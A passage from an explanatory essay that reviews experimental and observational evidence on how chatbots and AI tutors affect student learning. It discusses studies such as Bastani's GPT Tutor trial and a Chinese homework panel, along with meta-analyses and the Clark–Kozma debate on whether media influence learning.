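The third step of the argument against chatbots is that users don't replace the work they save. On average, students with AI did replace some of it. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Students without AI spent 53% of that time on drafting, editing and other writing, and 45% on reading and searching. Access to AI moved about five percentage points of students' time out of writing, mostly into reading and searching. But the students had to stay in the room for most of an hour, with little else to do. Contractor and Reyes caution that many students ordinarily use AI to finish sooner, so their results do not mean that wider use of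 AI would raise learning overall.

The researchers then used an AI model to sort the students' conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 49% of users as working with ChatGPT, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% as having ChatGPT do the work, mainly by drafting text. The rest did both or went off topic. The table shows how far ahead each group was of students without AI, in standard deviations.

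| Outcome | Asked for explanations | Had text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay quality, same day | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality, a week later without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The contrast is clearest in the essays. Students who used AI to generate text handed in much better essays on the day, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI, so their early advantage came from the AI's help.

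The difference in what the two groups knew is much less certain. The percentages imply about 35 people in the first group and 23 in the second. Groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, and after a week their test results were 0.10 apart. Students who had text generated may have learned nearly as much as the others, perhaps because they still had to read what they handed in. The researchers assigned access to the chatbot but let students choose how to use it, so even a clear difference would not show that asking for explanations caused it.

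Contractor and Reyes also combined 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was 0.18 standard deviations in favour of AI, but the estimates varied widely. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from settings where it acted as a coach. Unrestricted access can also help. In a trial by Gan and colleagues, described in an appendix to the paper, medical students in China reviewed orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on a 214-question exam taken without help.

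### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found much larger differences between patterns of use. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

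In a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was fairly large (*d* = 0.74), and largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone, so they had practised this skill. They also reported learning more. Those with the assistant finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain.

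Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns.

| What people did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the code written, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had all the code written | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
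| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged 33%. The two people in the top row let the AI write the code, as did the people who scored 39%. The two groups differed mainly in what they asked next. If this holds up, people can still learn when a chatbot does the work, provided they then study the result.

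But that result comes from two people, and all the groups are so small that one unusual person could change an average by ten points or more. The programmers also chose their own patterns of use. In the worst-scoring group, someone who asks the AI to fix the same program ten times may have learned little because they kept asking, or may have kept asking because they didn't understand Trio. Not understanding Trio would also explain why that group took the longest.

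The instructions may have made AI look worse. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them the same however much they learned. People with more time and a reason to learn Trio well might have asked different questions.

### Two and a half years of homework

These experiments lasted an hour or two each. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 secondary pupils in a county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had started using AI, and around 80% said they had already started.

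The pupils chose whether to use AI, so the researchers couldn't simply compare users with non-users. Instead, they used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's scores changed. If a pupil's average falls from 100 to 82 after starting to use AI, and the average of pupils who never use it rises from 100 to 102 over the same months, the estimated effect is −20. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Before the users started, the two groups' scores had followed almost identical paths.

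| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores, after 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment, after 6–10 months | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams, after 6–10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam, after 2 years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam, after 2 years or more | −18% |

The fall in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations, is extraordinarily large. Averaging each pupil's marks across subjects inflates the figure by reducing the spread, but the fall in mathematics alone is still 0.84. By comparison, a review cited by Contractor and Reyes found a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes.

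Strömberg and colleagues report that falls this large almost never happened without AI. Only five pupils who were not using it dropped by more than 20% within six months. It is therefore unlikely that the AI users' falls were caused by something that merely coincided with their AI use, such as illness or a loss of interest in school. But some pupils may have already decided to stop doing their homework and taken up AI for that purpose.

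The researchers did not see what pupils typed, so they inferred the pattern of use from homework time. Pupils without AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% spent less. They got high marks for homework and very low marks in exams, as one would expect if AI was doing the homework.

The other users took between 50 and 65 minutes. They did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Their homework marks were higher, which suggests they did use AI for their homework. Their exam scores before they started using AI were close to average. They seem to have found a way of using AI that did little or no harm to their exam results.

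Strömberg and colleagues warn that this link between time and exam results may not be causal. They estimate that AI saved pupils two to three hours of homework a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% fall in exam scores. Pupils who have AI do their weekend homework may also have it do smaller tasks during the week. Those who still spend an hour on their homework may have stricter parents, or may know better how to learn with AI. If they do better because they know how to learn with AI, making the others spend longer on homework might not help.

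Two other results fit the idea that habits matter. Exam scores fell by about 5% among pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week, and by 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. The estimated harm after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, even though the tools had become better at doing homework. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting.

The pupils who had been doing best lost the most, 24% against 16% for the weakest third. The shorter experiments by Lehmann and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes suggest the opposite, because in them the students with the least prior knowledge or the lowest grades tended to benefit least from AI. Good pupils may have had more to lose by skipping homework that had been working for them.

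*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a commercial mathematics platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less from them after ChatGPT appeared. This study was also observational, relying on differences in how easily students could use AI for a problem and whether someone was supervising them.

### AI use and PISA scores

In September 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the results of PISA 2025, its international test of 15-year-olds. According to the results, 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. One chapter, *Student school life and beyond*, compares students' science scores by what they use chatbots for and how often.

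The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments averaged 509 points, while those who did so every day or almost every day averaged 481. The gap is 28 points. In its foreword to the results, the OECD describes a 25-point fall in reading as more than a year of learning.

The gap in scores between students who use AI and those who don't depends on what they use it for. Students who never used AI to summarise texts or research a new topic scored highest. But after the OECD accounted for family background, students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as those who never used it for that purpose. Daily and occasional users scored lower.

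These are correlations, and the OECD notes that they may reflect who uses AI as well as what AI does. Students who used AI once or twice a year to summarise a text scored lower than those who never did, and also lower than those who did it about once a week. Two summaries a year can hardly lower a science score, so the occasional users must have differed in other ways. Family wealth doesn't explain why non-users did better, because they tended to come from poorer families, but their interests, confidence or difficulties at school might. For example, a student who finds writing hard has more reason to let AI draft an essay, and may have struggled with science anyway.

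### The selection problem

People who ask good questions might have learned well with any method. Researchers call this selection, and it can produce a large difference in learning between patterns of use even when the patterns themselves have no effect.

Suppose 200 students take a test, and their scores don't depend on how they study. The 100 who are keen on biology will score 80%, and the other 100 will score 60%. Among the keen students, 80 ask a chatbot for explanations and 20 ask for answers. Among the others, 20 ask for explanations and 80 ask for answers.

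| Pattern | Keen students | Other students | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for explanations | 80 | 20 | 76% |
| Asked for answers | 20 | 80 | 64% |

Students who asked for explanations score 12 points higher, although what they asked had no effect on anyone's score. A researcher who knew which students were keen could compare equally keen students and would find no gap. In practice, researchers usually have a test of prior knowledge, which is useful but doesn't measure how much a student wants to understand the subject that day.

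Randomly assigning access to AI shows the average effect of access across the different ways people use it. But when researchers divide users by what they typed, they are comparing self-selected groups, so that comparison is not randomized.

| Study | Who decided whether to use AI | Who decided how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues, laboratory | Researchers decided who had access | Students, though one group couldn't copy and paste |
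| Lehmann and colleagues, courses | Students, except when ChatGPT broke down | Students |
| Contractor and Reyes | Researchers decided who had access | Students |
| Shen and Tamkin | Researchers decided who had access | Programmers |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Pupils | Pupils |
| OECD | Students | Students |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers decided when pupils also took notes |
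| Lepennetier and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers decided who explained the subject first |

### Experiments that assign a pattern

Only the last two studies in the table randomly assigned people to do something besides read the chatbot's replies, so they deserve the most weight on whether changing a habit changes learning. Their results are disappointing.

Having pupils take notes while using a chatbot improved their scores by less than 0.15 standard deviations, and having students explain a subject before they consulted a chatbot lowered their transfer scores. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers chose their own patterns of use, and the scores of the high-scoring and low-scoring groups differed by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

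The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but selection would produce this kind of contrast, with large gaps between habits people choose and small effects from habits researchers impose. Another explanation is that the researchers assigned the wrong habits. Taking notes isn't one of the five patterns, and Daniel might gain more from explaining the heart after reading about it and then asking the chatbot to check his explanation.

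People may also follow an instruction without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt, like the pupils who copied their notes from the chatbot. Others ignore instructions. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings.

Fuller guidance may work better. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which guided study with AI led to better results than unguided access. Schools also try to teach better habits. About six in ten students in the OECD's survey had taken lessons that involved judging the quality of AI-generated information. Among these students, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than those who used it less often or not at all. This is another correlation, and students from wealthier families were more likely to have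 had the lessons.

Blocking copy and paste made asking for solutions more trouble, and students asked for fewer of them without anyone telling them to study differently. A chatbot's designers can go further, for example by having it withhold help until the user has attempted the problem.

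## How the design of an AI tutor changes what is learned

An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to teach, for example by giving hints instead of answers. A tutor and an ordinary chatbot can run on the same language model and differ only in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a designer gives the model. Researchers can randomly assign people to use one or the other, but they can't easily assign people different habits of use.

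### One model, two sets of instructions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested three ways of practising maths with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

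The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. A third had their notes, textbook and GPT Tutor, which looked the same as GPT Base but had a longer prompt. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts for one problem, which is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The GPT Base prompt told the model to tutor the student and to follow the student's instructions carefully. If a student asked for the answer, the model usually gave it.

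The GPT Tutor prompt told the model never to give the full solution. The model had to ask what the pupil had tried and where they were stuck, then start with the smallest possible hint. If a pupil typed the right answer without any working, the model had to ask for an explanation.

The prompt also contained material from the school's teachers, including the solution in steps. The original line has a slope of 2/3, and parallel lines have the same slope, so the new line is

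*y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), or 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0

The teachers also listed likely mistakes. For example, a pupil might see the 2 in front of *x* and think the slope is 2. The model then had to point out that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

| Average score | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tool | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without it | 32% | 27% | 32% |

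Relative to pupils without AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. GPT Base then lowered exam scores by 17%, which is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor users scored within half a point of pupils without AI in the exam, with a 95% confidence interval from about three points worse to two points better. GPT Tutor's longer prompt therefore removed most or all of the harm, but its users' much higher practice scores led to little or no gain in the exam.

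Pupils who used GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what pupils remembered later.

### Copied answers or wrong answers

GPT Tutor withheld solutions from pupils, but it had also been given the correct ones, so it is unclear from the scores alone which change removed the harm. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils who used it might have done badly in the exam because it had taught them wrong methods.

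Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause. Pupils did worse on practice problems where GPT Base often made logical errors, but these errors did not clearly add to the harm on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic ones more easily. Pupils using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Those using GPT Tutor gradually learned to attempt answers and ask for help.

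Practice scores counted towards final grades, so pupils had a reason to copy. A plain chatbot might do less harm where practice earns no marks.

A more accurate chatbot might also do less harm. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss in the same analysis is 3.5 points, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could be zero. Current models would rarely get such problems wrong, but pupils would then have even less reason to check the answers they copied.

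It is harder to explain why GPT Tutor didn't help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them answers. But the records don't fit this well: pupils sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem as they got used to it, and spent 13% more time with it than others did with GPT Base. It is also possible that pupils without AI were already practising in a way that only a very good tutor could improve on, since they had to work out answers for themselves with a textbook beside them.

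### Giving pupils a reason to use the hints

Designers can also change the learning platform around the chatbot. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee, who practised on a maths website with videos, exercises and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned some pupils to a "mastery" rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. An answer from the AI is of little use under this rule, because the pupil still has to solve the next question.

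Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get their next attempt right. About a week later, pupils took a short test without help. Among those under the mastery rule, AI users scored about three percentage points higher on the question about the first exercise they had practised. They did no better than the others on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised.

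Adding AI raised scores by about as much as practising the topic at all, roughly three points, so it about doubled the benefit of the session, though the result was only marginally significant. The mastery rule without AI made pupils attempt between four and five more questions in the first exercise but brought no clear gain a week later, so extra practice alone was apparently not enough.

In another experiment, the tutor stayed the same and only the order of the problems changed. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Some students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For others, an algorithm chose the difficulty based on their results and their conversations with the AI tutor. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, so its average student would have beaten about 56%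 of the first group. This fits the idea of desirable difficulties, since a problem helps most when a student can only just solve it.

### A tutor against a class, and against a textbook

Some of the most encouraging results for AI tutors come from a Harvard physics course, where Kestin, Miller and colleagues randomly assigned students to learn from an AI tutor or in an active class (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). According to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor. The comparison was demanding because active classes had led to higher scores than polished lectures in the earlier experiment that Kestin and Miller worked on with Deslauriers.

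But nobody in the experiment learned the material from a text, so it doesn't compare a chatbot with reading. A student in a class has to follow the group's pace and share the instructor's attention, and either could explain why the tutor did better. Unlike the chatbot Daniel uses, the tutor was also designed by physics teachers for their own course, so his problem of not knowing what to ask hardly arose.

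The experiment also didn't test whether students would use the tutor by choice, because the researchers scheduled the "at-home" sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to The Hechinger Report. KQED reports that Kestin sees the tutor mainly as a way to introduce a topic before class, as professors do when they assign reading. To find out whether it introduces a topic better than a chapter does, researchers would need to compare students who used the tutor with students who read the chapter.

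In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with textbook material. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor after first reading alone, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first, which surprised the researchers.

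Adding restrictions to a tutor therefore doesn't always help students learn more. Students in this experiment had an incentive to do well in the exam, so they had little to gain from an answer they didn't understand. Getting help as soon as a passage is confusing may also make the rest of the text easier to follow. The experiment suggests that Ruth would learn more if she used a tutor while reading her chapter, but it doesn't show what would happen if she used the tutor instead of reading it.

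### When people can ignore the tutor

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced teaching modes for their chatbots: study mode in ChatGPT, learning mode in Claude and Guided Learning in Gemini. Like GPT Tutor, they lead the user through a problem with questions and hints. But they don't come with a teacher's list of likely mistakes for each problem, and a user who finds the hints annoying can open an ordinary chat. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a member of the research staff made sure that pupils using GPT Tutor used nothing else.

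In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial at the University of Maryland with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026). They randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors had selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer.

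In courses where some sections had the assistant and others didn't, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities by 0.90. A revised version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds that grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

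In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education professor Brendan Bartanen doubts that the assistant caused the fall in grades. He thinks some figures in the trial paper matter more than its headline. Only about 15% of the students who had access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor mode switched on. Bartanen argues that a tool so few students used should have had almost no effect on average, and that the trial mostly didn't test tutoring.

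Rough arithmetic supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and they were 15% of the class, each user would have to lose about 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations to produce the average fall. That would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, which a single session with a chatbot can't plausibly do.

Access could have affected students who never opened the assistant. For example, an official AI tool on the course website might have made them feel free to use ChatGPT for their assignments. The result could also be due to chance, since each group had only 15 instructors and a few who marked strictly or set fewer online activities could make a noticeable difference. Liu, Sweet and colleagues limit their findings to the assistant as instructors had set it up.

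The trial is better evidence about uptake. Most instructors kept the default setting, even though they had guidance on using the tool and a professional interest in teaching well. Students who want to finish an assignment may be even less likely to choose a slower mode, but students in the trial couldn't choose the mode.

Low use is an old problem in educational technology. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, cites a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such products as much as their makers recommend. She also describes a more popular AI tutor called Goblins, which Liu studied with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Their teachers assigned the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week or more. The pupils who solved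 at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths at the end of the year than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The more frequent users may simply have been keener to practise.

Experiments that leave out reluctant users can't show how large this problem is. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admission test for US graduate schools. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort, answered very fast or kept switching to other browser tabs. Excluding these sessions is sensible for measuring how well a tutor can teach, but many ordinary users behave this way.

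### Tutors that instructors design themselves

A much larger trial had the opposite result to the Maryland one. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and helped build them. Randomly chosen classes got the tools immediately, and the others waited a term.

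The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in an analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in an analysis of whole classes. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from just above zero to above 0.5. The researchers compared each class with its own results from earlier years, so an instructor who always marks strictly would not distort the outcome. They found no clear change in students' engagement or satisfaction.

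The instructors built exam practice tools, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays in which the AI played a client or a manager. Most of them made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. This was sometimes hard to enforce. One instructor rewrote the prompt several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions.

Li and colleagues, who include Hamsa Bastani, attribute the difference from earlier studies to the instructors, who knew their students and could improve the tools during the term. That may be part of the explanation, but teachers also supplied the solutions and likely mistakes for GPT Tutor. Another difference is that the Turkish pupils used the AI when they would otherwise have practised alone, while many of the university tools gave students extra practice and help outside class. The university trial also lasted whole terms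 instead of four sessions.

The trial can't show which tools worked, because the average class used AI for three different teaching purposes. It also can't show how much of the gain came from the AI, because an instructor who spends weeks thinking about where students get stuck may teach the course better.

### Why pooled reviews report benefits

Reviews that pool many studies usually report that AI helps, partly because reviewers often combine how well students perform with AI's help and how much they learn. Deng and colleagues, for example, found an average benefit of 0.7 for ChatGPT, but most of the studies of academic performance in their review either let students use ChatGPT during the test or didn't report whether they did.

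*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pooled only randomised trials. Twelve of them, with 955 students, tested how chatbots that explain things and give feedback affect theoretical knowledge. The average effect was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94), but the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.81 to 1.88.

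A confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average across all such trials. A prediction interval shows what to expect from one new trial, so it also has to allow for real differences between settings. Its usual formula is

average ± *t* × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the uncertainty in the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects in different settings, and *t* is about 2.2 for 12 studies. The published intervals imply an SE of about 0.18 and a τ of about 0.58, which gives

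0.53 ± 2.2 × √(0.18² + 0.58²) ≈ 0.53 ± 1.34

Most of the width comes from τ. More trials of the same kind would estimate the average more precisely but would not reduce the differences between settings. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a chatbot would lower scores in roughly one setting in five. A medical school that introduces a chatbot therefore can't assume it will get the average benefit, or any benefit.

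The average may be too high. In 55 of the review's 66 trials, students knew which group they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried. In 39, the comparison group had its usual teaching, so the AI group may have gained from extra explanations and practice, regardless of whether they came from an AI. Most trials tested students immediately, and only five tested them again between a week and three months later. Lai and colleagues checked each trial for six possible sources of bias, but not for the use of AI during the test, so their review doesn't show how many trials measured how well students performed with AI help.

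Model quality doesn't seem to explain why some studies find larger benefits than others. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review, found no significant difference between results with ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. It attributes this to tasks that rarely needed the stronger model's abilities.

The Turkish experiment shows how much a pooled result can depend on which scores a reviewer picks. Averaged over GPT Base and GPT Tutor, AI raised practice scores by about 0.87 standard deviations and lowered exam scores by about 0.10. A reviewer could therefore record the same experiment as a large benefit or a small loss. Averaging the two tutors also hides the fact that only GPT Base, the plain chatbot, did clear harm.

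## Is the harm in the tool or in its use?

The argument against chatbots ends with the claim that any loss of learning comes from the tool, not from how people use it. Plato described a similar charge against writing nearly 2,400 years ago.

### An old complaint about writing

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, the Egyptian god who invented writing. Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus thinks people will stop practising their memory because they can rely on written marks. He also thinks they will gain "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", because they will read a great deal without a teacher.

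In modern terms, Thamus predicts offloading and an illusion of understanding. Research on recall practice supports part of his reasoning, since people who only reread a text forget more of it than people who practise recalling it. But writing doesn't stop anyone from practising. Ruth can close her book and recite what she has read, so Thamus's prediction is about what most people will do once they no longer need to remember.

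Socrates also makes a complaint that applies more to books than to chatbots. He compares written words to figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text can't adapt to its reader or answer an objection. Socrates prefers live conversation, and in this respect Daniel's chatbot comes closer to his ideal than Ruth's chapter does.

Thamus condemns writing for its effect on people in general, but Socrates accepts that it has a good use. It can remind people of what they already know, for example when an author has grown old and forgetful.

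### Trucks and groceries

Educational researchers have argued about the same question since 1983, when the psychologist Richard Clark reviewed decades of studies comparing educational media. Clark argued that where one medium seemed to teach better than another, the content or the teaching method had changed too. He compared media to the trucks that deliver groceries, which don't affect anyone's nutrition.

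Clark (1994), in *Media will never influence learning*, challenged other researchers to find a medium that nothing else could replace. If two media can produce the same learning for the same student and task, he reasoned, the cause must be something they share. Media still differ in cost and access, so Clark thought designers should choose the cheapest one that works. When two researchers cited a computer simulation that taught people to fly, he replied that people had learned to fly before computers existed. Laing (2015), in *The Media Debate*, objects that crashing a simulated jet does not have the same consequences as crashing a real one.

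The education researcher Robert Kozma replied to Clark in 1991 and again in 1994, arguing that a medium's capabilities make some teaching methods possible. *Will Media Influence Learning?* (Kozma, 1994) gives the example of ThinkerTools, a program in which pupils used a joystick to push a dot around a screen. Each push applied a force to the dot, which moved according to Newton's laws. After using it for 45 minutes a day for two months, 42 sixth graders were better at predicting how forces move real objects than students about six years older who had studied mechanics from a textbook.

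Kozma thinks the moving dot helped because beginners can't yet picture such motion correctly. But the pupils also made predictions, worked in groups and debated which laws explained what they saw. Kozma accepts that these activities contributed too, so the comparison can't show how much the computer added.

His other main example fits Clark's view better than his own. Two groups of pupils watched the same video story, in which a man has to work out whether he can get his boat home before sunset. One group then solved the problems in the story with a teacher's guidance, while the other practised similar problems unconnected to the story. On a new video problem, the first group averaged 58% and the second 29%. Both groups had watched the video, so the difference must have come from the teaching.

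But Kozma argues against separating the medium from the method, because in a good design the medium makes possible a method that takes advantage of it. He also thinks Clark is wrong to look only for conditions that are necessary for learning, because people who want to bring about learning need to know which conditions are sufficient. Daniel doesn't need a chatbot to test him on heart valves, since a friend with a list of questions could do it, but at eleven at night the chatbot may be his only option.

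The same reasoning applies to harm. Pupils could always copy a friend's homework or pay someone to do it, so a chatbot is replaceable in Clark's sense here too. But a chatbot does the homework almost for free, so far more pupils may avoid doing it themselves. Clark would call that a difference in cost and access, but if the lower cost leads more pupils to skip practice, it also affects how much they learn.

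### The case that the tool is neutral

Clark wrote before chatbots existed, but his argument extends to them easily:

1. Any teaching method that works in one medium can work in another.
2. Groups that get the same content and method learn equally well, whatever the medium.
3. So if one group learns less, the cause is its content or method.
4. A chatbot is a medium.
5. So if chatbot users learn less, the chatbot itself isn't the cause.

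VanLehn's physics experiments support the second premise, because students mostly learned about as much from a text as from a dialogue with the same content. Bastani's results also fit the argument, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same language model but only GPT Base clearly harmed learning.

A milder version of this view is common today. According to *Looking beyond the hype*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, Bauer and colleagues argue that AI's effect on learning depends on how thoughtfully people implement it and is not inherently good or bad.

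Clark's objection also weakens the evidence that chatbots help. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked 63 comparisons behind the average benefit of 0.7 that Deng and colleagues reported. Both groups clearly got the same general kind of teaching in only 11 of them. The teaching differed in 19, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group, for example because only its members got feedback. The other 33 were not described in enough detail to tell.

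ChatGPT users learned significantly more in 27 of the comparisons that tested learning directly and without ChatGPT's help. Only one of the 27 clearly matched the two groups on teaching method, practice for the test and study time. Lawson and colleagues found similar problems in the studies included in Wang and Fan's review, which had reported an even larger benefit. The journal retracted that review in April 2026 because discrepancies reduced confidence in its analysis.

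In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a smaller check. They think researchers can't yet attribute the gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled average could be too low or too high. Comparing poorly matched groups can't show that ChatGPT makes no difference, so these checks don't test Clark's second premise for chatbots.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A truck carries food that someone else loaded, but a chatbot composes what it delivers, and the result depends on the user's question and the company's instructions. Lawson and colleagues had planned to check whether both groups received the same content, but gave up because ChatGPT's content changes with every prompt.

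They also had to decide which features belonged to ChatGPT. They counted personalised feedback as part of the tool, but Clark could call it a teaching method, since a human teacher can personalise feedback too. Whether the medium makes a difference therefore depends partly on which features a researcher counts as part of it.

Even if Clark is right, users aren't necessarily to blame. A chatbot's hidden instructions are part of the method in his sense, and the company writes them. If those instructions lead the chatbot to hand over every answer, the company has chosen a poor method for teaching.

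### The case for a built-in tendency

Melumad and Yun hold that the problem lies in something chatbots do by nature. They describe presenting results as a summary, instead of a set of links, as an inherent feature of language models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A chatbot gives its user a finished synthesis.
2. A finished synthesis spares the user the work of finding, interpreting and combining sources.
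3. That work leads to deeper knowledge.
4. So people who learn from a chatbot tend to gain shallower knowledge, even when the facts are the same.

Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* describes the appeal of chatbots as being able to ask a question, get a polished synthesis and move on. On this view, Daniel could be conscientious and still learn less than someone who had searched the web, because the chatbot had done the most instructive part of the work for him.

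But a chatbot doesn't have to give a synthesis. GPT Tutor withheld solutions, and Daniel can ask an ordinary chatbot for a reading list or a quiz. Syntheses also aren't unique to chatbots, since encyclopaedias have offered them for centuries. In one of Melumad and Yun's experiments, the summaries that Google shows above its links had a similar effect to ChatGPT's. The drawback they found may therefore apply to ready-made summaries in general. Summaries also have advantages. Reder and Anderson found that students remembered the main points of textbook chapters better from summaries.

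Melumad and Yun could reply that chatbots give a synthesis by default and that most people accept it. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, because a default influences what people do without forcing them.

### What a tool invites people to do

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The calculator analogy*, defend a position between these two. They use the term affordances for the actions a technology makes possible or constrains, and stress that affordances also influence which actions people are drawn to. A spellchecker, for example, lets people correct their spelling, but after years of using one they may pay less attention to spelling as they write because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

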